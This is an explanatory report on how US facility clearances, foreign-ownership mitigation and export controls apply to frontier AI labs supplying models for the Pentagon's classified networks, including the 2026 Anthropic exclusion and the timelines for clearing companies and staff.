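# Facility clearances, foreign-ownership mitigation and export controls applied to AI labs

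## The three sets of rules and where the frontier labs stand

Facility clearances, foreign-ownership mitigation and export controls are three sets of US rules about who may see sensitive information and technology held by private organizations. A facility clearance means the government has determined that a company, as a legal entity, may access classified information up to a stated level. Mitigation of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) limits what a foreign investor or parent can do or learn inside such a company. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign people, including foreign colleagues in the same office. All three developed around makers of aircraft, weapons and electronics. They now matter to frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose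 AI models) because the US military runs models of this kind on its classified networks.

### What each set of rules protects

The clearance rules protect classified information, graded Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by the damage that disclosure could do. Companies hold such information under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), whose rulebook is the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). A facility clearance applies to a legal entity, not a building. The entity may be a parent, a subsidiary or a whole corporation, and is the one to which an agency would release information. Five agencies have authority over the programme: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most companies deal with the Defense Counterintelligence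 and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department.

A company needs a facility clearance when its work requires access to classified information, which the rulebook defines as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of it. A contract that requires access is a classified contract even if its own text is unclassified, and the same rules cover bidding and negotiation that involve classified information. A lab that supplies the military with a chatbot for unclassified office work does not need a clearance for it. A lab cannot apply for a clearance by itself, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Keeping classified material on the company's own premises requires a separate approval.

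FOCI mitigation protects the same secrets from foreign owners or creditors who could pressure a company's management. Foreign interests include foreign governments, businesses organised under foreign law, and any individual who is not a US citizen or national. DCSA reviews these interests when it considers a company for clearance, and again when ownership changes. If it finds that a foreign interest has real power over the company, the company must adopt a mitigation instrument. These instruments range from a board resolution to an arrangement that gives the foreign owner's votes to US citizens whom the government has cleared. The requirement applies only to companies that want classified work, so a lab that wants none can sell shares to a Gulf sovereign fund without signing any such instrument.

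The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review foreign investment in an AI lab whether or not the lab holds a clearance. It reviews foreign takeovers of US businesses. It also reviews some smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, for instance where the investor would get a board seat or access to non-public technical information. CFIUS can impose conditions similar to FOCI mitigation, and people confuse the two. But CFIUS examines a transaction, while DCSA examines a company and all of its existing owners, and passing one review does not determine the outcome of the other.

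Export controls restrict transfers of technology, most of it unclassified and much of it the company's own invention. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles, the technical data behind them, and "defence services" such as helping a foreign person to design, test or use a listed weapon. Sending controlled source code abroad is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign colleague in San Francisco, which the law treats as a "deemed export" to that colleague's country. Export controls bind every company, whether or not it has ever had a government contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took its two newest models offline in June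 2026 because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them.

### The lines through a workforce

Who counts as American or foreign differs under each of these rules, so a lab subject to all of them cannot sort its staff just once.

| Line | Rule that draws it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens and everyone else | Personnel clearances under the NISP | Only citizens can hold a clearance. A non-citizen can at most get a limited access authorisation, which stops at Secret. |
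| US persons and foreign persons | Export law (EAR and ITAR) | Citizens, lawful permanent residents and protected refugees and asylees may receive controlled technology in the United States without a licence. Everyone else is a foreign person. |
| One country of nationality and another | Licensing under the EAR and ITAR | For a foreign person, nationality decides whether the employer needs a licence and how likely approval is. The EAR vary by technology and country; the ITAR nearly always require a licence or an exemption. |

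Suppose a research team includes an Indian citizen with a green card, a Canadian on a work visa and a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Under export law, the Indian researcher is a US person, and the lab may show her any controlled technology it has. She still cannot hold a clearance, and if she owns founder's shares she counts as a foreign interest for FOCI purposes, because that definition depends on citizenship and not on permanent residence. Her two colleagues are both foreign persons, but the EAR require a licence for Canadians in few cases and for Chinese citizens in many, and the State Department's policy is to refuse ITAR licences for China. The EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, whereas the ITAR count every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. A researcher who gave up a Chinese passport for a Canadian one is therefore Canadian under the EAR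 but is still treated as Chinese as well under the ITAR.

### Who does classified work in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and xAI all have agreements to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic, which got there before them, is out.

The current arrangements grew from contracts that the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced in July 2025. Each of the four labs could receive up to $200 million to build prototypes. Drawing on more than 400 pages of records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit, Biddle (2026) describes those prototypes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* as the basis of the tools now on classified networks. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, Anthropic described its Claude models as reportedly the only frontier AI then on the Department's classified systems.

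By then its rivals had already signed. xAI reached a deal in February 2026 to put its Grok models on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract update on 27 February that permits use across the military's classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists them as SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection, a model developer, had not yet released a model to the public.

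The terms are mostly secret. Warren complained that the Department had told Congress little except that the agreements allow all "lawful operational use". By September Biddle had obtained one contract covering classified deployment, OpenAI's, and was waiting for the government to produce the others.

An agreement to supply a model is also weaker evidence than a model in use. The most specific public statements about use come from Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, reported in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael said about 90% of classified work had already moved off Anthropic's models, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. He also described users of Maven, the intelligence and targeting software supplied by the contractor Palantir, working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and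 with Grok. Michael was Anthropic's counterpart in the failed negotiations, so his claim that users prefer the replacements should be treated with caution. But he is well placed to know which models are in use, and he did not name Google's Gemini when describing Maven.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. The portal is unclassified, so a lab's presence on it is not evidence of classified work. News of the military "adopting" a model is easy to misread on this point.

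Anthropic's exclusion resulted from its refusal to let the Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department acted under two supply-chain statutes, not under the clearance or foreign-ownership rules. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September, a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026, which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department). The September ruling keeps Claude out. The 2018 Act lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and also bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work, so a cleared integrator cannot use Claude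 in its work for the Department either. Winning both cases would not have restored Anthropic's business with the Department, since the California judge accepted that the Department may choose its own vendor.

The exclusion has limits. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), read the original designation as covering only Claude's use as a direct part of the Department's contracts, which would leave a contractor's other business unaffected. The exclusion was also incomplete within the Defense Department, where the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, according to news reports that the California judge cited.

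### Which companies hold clearances

DCSA publishes no register of the legal entities that hold facility clearances, so the public has to rely on court records and on what companies choose to disclose.

Among the frontier labs, the firmest evidence of a facility clearance concerns Anthropic, which is now under a supply-chain exclusion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This came from Anthropic's own evidence, but DCSA belongs to the Department that Anthropic was suing, and the judge listed the grant among the undisputed facts. Public evidence on clearances is rarely stronger. It does not show, however, whether the clearance is still in force in December 2026. The exclusion doesn't settle this, because it only bans buying, and withdrawing a clearance would be a separate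 decision. Anthropic told a court during the dispute that its employees' personnel clearances "remain in place today", according to a filing quoted on longform.social.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises cleared engineers working alongside the military and cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but does not mention a facility clearance. Cleared staff suggest that the company is cleared, since contractor staff normally get their clearances through a cleared employer. But they do not establish it, because the Code of Federal Regulations also lets agencies give individuals access to classified information outside the NISP.

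For Google and xAI, it is also unclear which company's clearance matters. Google's 2025 award went to Google Public Sector, its subsidiary for government customers, and a clearance for that subsidiary would not cover Google DeepMind, the separate unit whose researchers build Gemini. SpaceX acquired xAI's holding company on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI did not inherit whatever clearance SpaceX needs to launch military and intelligence satellites, because a parent company's clearance does not pass to its subsidiaries. If xAI's people need access, either their own company needs a determination or SpaceX has to employ them in an entity that already has one. The May roster names SpaceX as the party but does not specify who does the work.

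A lab's model can also run on a classified network without the lab having access to classified information. The Defense Department used Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national-security customers, through partner companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's part in deployment as handing the model to the Department or to a prime contractor. After that, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and cloud providers and the Department did the security testing. A supplier in that position learns nothing classified from the deployment, so only the company that hosts the model and the integrator that builds it into military software need clearance for it.

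OpenAI describes a more involved role, in which its models stay in the cloud, it runs and updates the safety software around them, and its cleared staff take part. Anyone who runs that software on a classified network will probably see classified prompts eventually, so they need a security clearance.

Anthropic is the lab with a facility clearance grant on the public record, although the way the two labs deploy their models might suggest that OpenAI holds a clearance and Anthropic never needed one. One plausible reason is that Anthropic did more than supply a model. According to the same filing, it also had a 2024 project with the Energy Department to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. The way a lab deploys its model, like its contracts, is therefore a poor guide to whether it holds a clearance.

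Approvals of computer systems make a lab's status even harder to determine, because they apply to a cloud environment. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are grades of cloud security for unclassified but sensitive information. The May 2026 agreements concern Level 6, for information up to Secret, and Level 7, a label officials use for networks above that. A lab's model can run at Level 6 inside Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud while the lab itself holds no clearance. Anyone who needs to establish a lab's status should ask for the exact legal name of the cleared entity, the level of its clearance, whether it may store classified material on its own premises, and whose employees can read the prompts.

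## Getting the company cleared

A lab's clearance starts with a sponsor, the government agency or cleared contractor that wants its work. Sponsorship can come as early as the bidding stage if the lab needs classified information to prepare its bid. The sponsor files the request in DCSA's online system, and DCSA checks that the work requires access. Kitzman (2025), in *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI*, a briefing from DCSA's vetting office, calls this the "bona fide need". A lab that only wants to be ready for future work does not have one. Showing this need can be difficult for labs because a model can run in another company's classified cloud without its developer seeing anything, so the sponsor has to explain why the lab's own people also need access.

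*Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's article for a job board that serves cleared workers, reports that as of December 2025 DCSA received 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returned 67% of them as incomplete. The reasons are mostly clerical. DCSA explained its rejections to NISPPAC (2024), the committee through which industry advises the government on the programme. Of the rejected packages, 73% had missing or wrong information on the DD-254, the form that sets out a contract's security requirements, and 63% had company documents that contradicted each other or public databases. The customer or prime contractor normally completes the DD-254, so their mistakes can make a lab lose its place in the queue.

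Since March 2023, an applicant has had one chance to correct a returned package before DCSA drops it, according to *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The applicant gets another chance if the correction raises new questions. When DCSA rejects a sponsorship request, it tells the lab but refers it to the sponsor for the details, according to the agency's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023), so it makes sense for the lab to ask to read the DD-254 before the sponsor files it.

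### The tests and the timetable

The Code of Federal Regulations sets nine conditions that a company must meet to get a clearance and keep it. Some are matters of record. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have behaved lawfully in business. Its three main security officials must hold clearances and not be barred from government contracts, and it needs enough cleared employees to run a security programme. The rest leave much to DCSA's judgement. The company's access must serve a legitimate government need, foreign influence over it must not be too great, and it must not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests".

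A facility clearance has no expiry date, but DCSA may end it administratively once a company no longer needs access to classified information. Anthropic could lose its clearance this way. Most Defense Department work is closed to the company, so to keep its clearance it would have to show a need elsewhere, perhaps at the Energy Department, where it has had a classified project before.

The lab has 20 days after DCSA accepts the sponsorship to upload its corporate documents, its list of key management personnel and a questionnaire on foreign interests. The managers who need personnel clearances have 45 days to submit their own applications. Twenty days is very short for a lab with customers and suppliers around the world, because one question covers any agreement with a foreign person. At the March meeting recorded in NISPPAC (2026), an industry member complained that this question alone takes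 months of internal coordination. A lab therefore has to start answering the questionnaire before it has a sponsor.

After a company meets both deadlines, DCSA still has to clear the managers, finish its own assessment of the company, settle how any foreign influence will be mitigated and hold an orientation meeting before it grants a clearance. It publishes no processing times for these steps, and Jones quotes the agency as "unable to provide a timeline". The best available guide for a frontier lab is Anthropic's 18 months for a Top Secret clearance.

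The government can shorten the wait. DCSA may grant an interim clearance while investigations continue. An agency may also request a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract if it shows a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. DCSA confirms that clearance only to the agency that requested it. A limited clearance would suit a one-off classified evaluation of a model, but the lab could not use it to bid for anyone else's work.

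In March 2026, DCSA had a draft of a new version of its handbook for applicants, meant to reduce the number of rejected sponsorship packages. The *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026) by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, lists the changes industry wanted in that handbook.

### Who must hold a clearance

A company's key management personnel include its senior management official, facility security officer and insider threat official, anyone with a majority of the stock, and anyone else with authority to influence the company's management or its classified work. The senior management official has ultimate authority over operations, so in a lab cleared as a whole this would normally be the chief executive. That official must stay fully informed about the classified work and cannot delegate accountability for it. The facility security officer runs security from day to day.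 The insider threat official runs the programme for spotting employees who might misuse their access, and may also be the facility security officer.

| Person or body | Needs a clearance? | Can the board exclude them from access instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management official | Yes, at the company's level | Only temporarily, after a change of official, while a cleared employee covers the duties |
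| Facility security officer and insider threat official | Yes, at the company's level | No, and neither post may stand empty |
| Information system security manager | Yes, if the company runs classified systems on its premises | No |
| Other directors, officers and majority holders | DCSA decides | Yes, if DCSA agrees |
| Parent company | DCSA decides | Yes, if DCSA agrees |

To exclude someone from access to classified information, the board must affirm that the person does not need it, will not have it and can be kept from it. The board must also affirm that the person's position gives them no means to harm the company's performance of its classified contracts. It can easily affirm this about a director who attends a few meetings a year on behalf of an investor, but would struggle to do so for a founder who controls the votes or a research chief who decides what the models will refuse to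 do. The board can also exclude someone from Top Secret information alone, which helps when a director has a Secret clearance and the company needs a Top Secret one.

A lab may have to change its structure if its leaders are not citizens. Only citizens can hold personnel clearances, so the board has to exclude non-citizen directors from access to classified information. It cannot exclude a non-citizen chief executive who serves as senior management official, because that post requires a clearance. Outside the exceptional cases covered by limited clearances, the lab would need somebody else with real authority over operations to fill the post. Often the practical solution is to set up a separate company with its own head.

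### Whole lab, subsidiary or supplier

A lab can get its model into classified use in three broad ways, which differ in how much of the lab DCSA supervises.

Clearing the whole lab makes the technical work easiest. The engineers who trained a model can work on its classified version without changing employer, provided they hold personnel clearances, and the lab can sign classified contracts itself. Anthropic appears to have done this, since the court record names the lab and no subsidiary. However, DCSA then takes an interest in the lab's entire board and all its investors. Its reviewers may arrive unannounced and examine "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor", which for a lab could include offices where nobody does government work. Setting up a government division inside the lab would not avoid this, because a division belongs to the same legal entity and a company's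 headquarters needs a clearance as high as any branch's.

A subsidiary can have a small board of US citizens and keep its own books, staff and security officers. Cooley GO's law-firm primer *Facility Security Clearance Basics* notes that some companies set up subsidiaries solely for US government business and design them around the demands of classified work. At least two frontier labs have contracted with the Pentagon through such subsidiaries. Google Public Sector received Google's 2025 award, and OpenAI Public Sector LLC received OpenAI's, according to the Defense Department's June 2025 contract announcement. Neither award shows whether the subsidiary holds a clearance. DCSA assesses parent and subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, the parent's must be at least as high as the subsidiary's, and much of the benefit of using a subsidiary is lost. Otherwise,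 an exclusion resolution bars the parent from access to classified information. Foreign ownership of the parent still counts in DCSA's review of the subsidiary.

Staffing is the subsidiary's weak point because a cleared company can request personnel clearances only for its own employees and consultants. To use the parent's best researchers on cleared work, the subsidiary has to hire them or engage them as consultants. The two companies can still share some overheads. If they share a site and both hold clearances, they may agree in writing to use common security services, subject to DCSA approval. DCSA (2026) also lets a corporate family appoint one insider threat official for all its cleared companies, as long as each company lists that person separately and DCSA receives a plan for running the programme.

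Excluding the parent is harder to justify when it is an AI lab than when it is an ordinary holding company. The lab trains the model, decides its safety behaviour and releases the updates, yet the resolution states that it cannot harm the subsidiary's classified work. The lab could reasonably reply that the wording concerns the cleared company's policies and practices, and that many suppliers provide things a contractor depends on without controlling how the contractor works. That reply is much stronger if the subsidiary has its own copy of the weights, with the right to run and modify it, and if the subsidiary's own cleared officials decide when to accept an update. The resolution would be difficult to defend if the parent could switch the model off remotely.

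The least burdensome option is to supply the model to a company that already has a clearance. The lab then has no officials to clear and no duties to DCSA. Anthropic's models reached classified networks this way, although Anthropic also had a clearance. However, the lab cannot see the work. Its engineers cannot investigate a failure on the spot, and they learn only what the customer is willing and able to tell them in unclassified form.

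Whether a lab needs a clearance also depends on its place in the chain of contracts. A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even when only the subcontractors see anything classified. A lab that signs directly with the Pentagon and leaves the classified operations to a cloud company therefore cannot rely on the cloud company's clearance. To avoid needing its own, it would have to sell to the cloud company instead, or sign a contract that can be performed without any classified access. The Pentagon made its May 2026 agreements with the labs themselves or their subsidiaries. If performing those agreements requires classified access, the entities that signed them need clearances no matter who runs the servers, but too few of the terms are public to tell.

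A pilot programme may soon spare small developers the cost of building a secure facility. According to industry's account at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, Congress created the programme to let small defence contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared systems. The developer and its staff would still need clearances.

Supplying the model to a cleared company is the obvious choice for a lab that only wants it available on classified networks. If the lab's own engineers have to see classified prompts or data, the lab needs a cleared entity. Clearing a subsidiary is better if the lab's board or capital is substantially foreign. Clearing the whole lab makes more sense if the work depends on researchers moving constantly between the commercial and classified versions.

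### Drawing the boundary around a model

An AI lab cannot separate classified work from the rest of its business as easily as a traditional contractor, which can keep its classified drawings in a locked room. This is because the classified version of a model starts as a commercial one. Many people without clearances, including foreign nationals, may have worked on the training run, and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are stored on commercial servers.

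Copying those weights onto a classified network should not make the original classified, since nothing classified has gone into it. But if engineers fine-tune the copy on classified documents, the new weights may be able to reproduce parts of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, derivative classification includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified, so the new material takes the markings of its source. The drafters were almost certainly not thinking of neural networks, but a cautious lab would treat the tuned weights, and every intermediate copy saved during training, as classified at the level of the data.

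From then on the two versions diverge. The lab can send improvements from the commercial model to the classified one, but it cannot bring the tuned weights back. When it releases a better commercial model, cleared staff have to repeat the fine-tuning on the classified side. A safety fault they find there may be just as serious in the commercial model, but the researchers best able to fix it may not be allowed to see the example that revealed it. The lab needs a way to reproduce such faults with unclassified test cases, and someone with the authority to decide that a test case is unclassified.

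The boundary also has to account for people's system privileges. An engineer with administrator rights over a server that holds classified prompts has access under the rulebook's definition, even if she never opens one. Remote support, shared logging tools and automatic backups need checking for the same reason, and a lab that maps only its rooms will miss most of these connections.

A spill occurs when classified information ends up on an unclassified system. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit for Congress, counted 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025, and most were spills that contractors reported themselves. Labs routinely copy data, logs and model checkpoints between machines, which makes spills easier to cause and harder to contain. The agency that owns the data decides whether the contractor may clean the affected drives or must destroy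 them. Having to destroy drives instead of cleaning them could be expensive for a lab with a large storage cluster. In March 2026 industry was still waiting for the Defense Department to settle how to clean solid-state drives, although the Energy Department had finished its own procedures.

A cleared company still needs separate approval for its rooms and computers. DCSA takes an average of 64 days to authorise a classified computer system, against a limit of 90. About 4,550 such systems are active across the programme. Accrediting secure premises takes longer, at 12 to 18 months according to industry members. Since January 2026 contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas by following DCSA's procedures, which should help with the simpler cases. A lab that waits for its company clearance before planning its building may then go a year or more without premises of its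 own for classified work.

### Staying cleared

A cleared company has to inspect its own security at least once a year. Its senior management official then certifies to DCSA in writing that the other key managers know the results and that the company has taken corrective action. The company also runs an insider-threat programme to gather and report signs that someone with access may misuse it. It reports possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI. It must tell DCSA about suspicious contacts, adverse information on cleared employees and any loss of classified material, and its final report on a loss must name whoever was responsible. After a cyber incident, the Defense Department can ask for access to the company's equipment to find out what was taken.

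Companies may not use a facility clearance in advertising, though they may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. This might be one reason OpenAI's public account of its Pentagon agreement mentions cleared engineers but not the company's own clearance status.

DCSA inspects companies less often than Defense Department guidance calls for. The guidance sets a review every 12 months if a company stores classified material or operates under foreign-ownership mitigation, and every 18 months otherwise. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. In fiscal year 2023 it had 9,611 reviews to do and completed 3,618, according to GAO. By 2025 it had raised the number of completed reviews to 4,634. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late.

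A company whose employees see classified material only at government sites or on other contractors' premises gets even lighter supervision. DCSA has assigned about 5,000 such facilities to a central office that works mostly remotely. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and participants in all 12 complained about that office, citing too few staff and little reduction in risk. A lab that sends a few cleared engineers to a customer's site would probably fall into this group. Anyone relying on a lab's clearance as evidence of good security should therefore ask when DCSA last reviewed the lab and which of the five ratings, from superior to unsatisfactory, it received.

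### Late reports, unclearable directors and invalidation

Frontier labs often raise money and replace executives, and many of these changes trigger a report. A company must report new key managers, a new name or address, stock transfers that affect control and any material change in foreign interests. It must also report talks that may reasonably lead to effective foreign control, even before a deal exists. Industry describes the limit for reporting significant foreign-interest changes as a strict 30 days and has asked for longer. DCSA's online system accepts only one change at a time, and each can take a long time to approve. The agency also monitors the news and automated data feeds, as Kitzman describes, so it may learn of a lab's funding round before the lab reports it. According to GAO, reporting failures accounted for 13% of the 1,032 DCSA-identified vulnerabilities still open in September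 2025.

A departure can put a company in breach immediately. If the only cleared security officer resigns, the company must at once appoint another employee who already holds a clearance, not one whose clearance is pending. A prudent lab has a deputy cleared in advance, if its contracts justify the access. A new chief executive, however, may take over while waiting for a clearance, provided that the board records a temporary exclusion and a cleared employee covers the security duties.

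A director who cannot get a clearance is a longer-lasting problem. If DCSA accepts an exclusion, the board passes the resolution and the director stays. If DCSA refuses because the director has too much influence over the classified work, the company has to reduce that influence, find another director or move the work into an entity the director does not run. All three options are unattractive to a founder with voting control, and it is far better to discover the problem before the sponsor files the package.

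DCSA can invalidate a company's clearance when the company falls out of compliance or a change leaves it unable to protect classified information. Invalidation is temporary and gives the company a chance to fix the problem. In the meantime, the company cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. It also cannot receive new classified material, so a lab could not take in more classified data for fine-tuning.

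If the company cannot or will not fix the problem, DCSA can revoke the clearance. The company then has to return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. For an AI lab, that would probably include any model weights it had tuned on classified data.

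## Clearing the staff who touch classified work

Once a lab has a facility clearance, each employee who will see classified information still needs a personal clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. A chief scientist with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot read the files of a classified project he does not work on.

### From nomination to access

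Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves, so the lab must nominate them. It first has to decide that a job on a classified contract requires access. The Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to nominate as few people as the work allows and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees", so a lab cannot clear researchers just in case it needs them for classified work later. It can nominate a new hire before she starts, provided that she has accepted a written offer and will begin within 45 days of getting her clearance.

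The nominee proves her citizenship, gives fingerprints and fills in the SF 86, a questionnaire about her foreign contacts, drug use, finances and police record. The lab's security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share it within the company, including with her manager, or use it for anything else.

Investigators then check records, interview people where necessary and pass the file to adjudicators, who make the decision. The adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. They weigh a person's whole life, including favourable facts, but must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

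While the investigation continues, DCSA can grant temporary access, still widely called an interim clearance, if nothing adverse has come up. It normally lasts a year at most, and the employee cannot appeal if DCSA withdraws it. There are no good public figures for how quickly contractors get temporary access. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency Performance Accountability Council that oversees vetting reform, gives the closest figure. Preliminary decisions that let people start work took an average of 24 days for the category that includes Top Secret jobs, but many agencies did not report, and the average mixes government employees with contractors.

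After clearing someone, the government keeps checking records about her through continuous vetting. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. An alert about an employee may now come at any time, and DCSA gives no deadline for resolving it. An industry representative complained, ExecutiveGov reported, that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. For a lab that often reassigns its engineers, this could be more disruptive than periodic reinvestigations were.

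### Compartmented and special-access work

Some classified work requires more than a Top Secret clearance. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that agencies divide into compartments, often to protect its sources. Special access programmes restrict access to particular projects, such as a new weapon, more tightly than their classification level requires. In both cases the government authority responsible for the information decides who gets access, even if DCSA has already cleared the person. An engineer who debugs a model for intelligence analysts would probably need SCI access.

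Most clearances don't require a polygraph, but some intelligence agencies require one for certain posts and may add medical or psychological tests. Close family abroad can also be an obstacle. According to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017), agencies use a formal waiver to grant access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) to someone whose immediate family live in a country that poses a heightened risk.

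A lab has little control over when its staff are cleared. At the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, an industry member complained that after more than a year the military departments still hadn't fixed the SCI nomination process or given contractors more authority to brief in their own staff. There are also no reliable figures for the wait. GAO cites a 2023 inspector general's review of seven intelligence organisations, which found that several had not recorded their processing times accurately.

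### What could hold up an AI researcher

Foreign relatives and contacts are likely to cause the most trouble, because AI labs recruit from all over the world. Under SEAD 4, a foreign relative, friend or professional associate is a concern if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. Adjudicators consider the country, and in particular whether it is known to target Americans for classified information. There is no list of banned countries, according to the think tank RAND's guide for applicants, *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). But a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai will find it harder to get a clearance than a colleague with parents in Toronto. She can help her case by fully reporting her contacts with them and showing deep ties to the United States, such as a spouse, children and a long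 career there.

Colleagues can count as foreign contacts too. Applicants must list non-citizens with whom they have close or continuing contact and to whom they are bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. Read literally, this could cover a co-author in the same lab who is on a work visa or even has a green card. The lab's security officer should ask DCSA how to treat co-workers and give every applicant the same advice, so that they all apply the same standard when listing colleagues.

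Foreign property and business interests matter if they are large enough to be used to pressure the applicant. A researcher with several million dollars of stock in a US lab can argue that her small flat in Warsaw is too minor to be used that way. A founder's stake in a foreign start-up is harder to defend, and she may have to sell it. Sudden wealth can also be a concern, but records showing that it came from a legal share sale should resolve it.

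Dual citizenship does not disqualify an applicant. Some agencies required applicants to give up foreign passports before 2017, but SEAD 4 does not. Applying for another country's citizenship can still count against an applicant, and so can entering or leaving the United States on a foreign passport.

Drug use is a common worry in California, where marijuana is legal under state law. Federal law governs clearances, and current users generally cannot hold one. Moving marijuana to a less restrictive federal schedule would not by itself change this, since SEAD 4 covers every controlled substance. Past use is much easier to overcome. The applicant can show that she has stopped and avoids the settings in which she used drugs, and she can sign a statement accepting that any future use is grounds for losing her clearance. A longer time since the last use also helps, so a lab should explain the rules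 to likely candidates long before it nominates them. Lying about drug use on the form often hurts an applicant more than the use itself.

Outside activities are the easiest problem to fix. Guideline L covers paid or voluntary work for a foreign government, organisation or person. For an AI researcher, this might be a visiting post at a foreign university or advice to a foreign start-up. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) says the concern can be mitigated if a security review finds no conflict, or if the researcher gives up the work when told there is one. It makes sense to list such commitments and ask about them before filing the questionnaire.

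### Non-citizens and the Limited Access Authorization

Only US citizens can hold a clearance. The most a non-citizen can get is a Limited Access Authorization, which DCSA may grant in rare cases to someone with unique or unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs. There must be no cleared or clearable citizen readily available to do the job, and a senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

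The authorisation does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence, nuclear weapons data or communications security. It also excludes anything the government has not approved for release to the researcher's country, which in practice should rule out Chinese citizens. These limits apply even to a leading AI researcher who is perhaps one of only a few people who understand a particular training method. A French researcher might get an authorisation to help with Secret logistics data, but she could not use it to work on a model that processes intelligence reports. She also cannot have interim access while she waits for a decision.

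The lab would also have to keep her from seeing anything outside her authorisation, which is difficult if one system holds prompts from many military users. Most non-citizens would realistically have to become citizens first, and their foreign ties would still count under SEAD 4.

### How long it takes

At a NISPPAC meeting on 2 September 2026, DCSA presented the latest figures for the average number of days a contractor's first clearance takes. ClearanceJobs reported them as follows.

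| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

These numbers look worse than earlier ones partly because DCSA now counts every case. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in March, but those figures excluded the slowest tenth of cases. Even so, the waits are far above the government's eventual targets of 40 days for the category that includes Secret clearances and 75 days for the one that includes Top Secret.

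Adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels. Investigations have been getting faster. Across all DCSA's customers, the average investigation time for the Top Secret category fell from 108 days to 82 between the second and third quarters of fiscal year 2026. The improvement is recent, since GAO found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances rose consistently from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. Even faster investigations will not help contractors much unless DCSA also decides cases faster.

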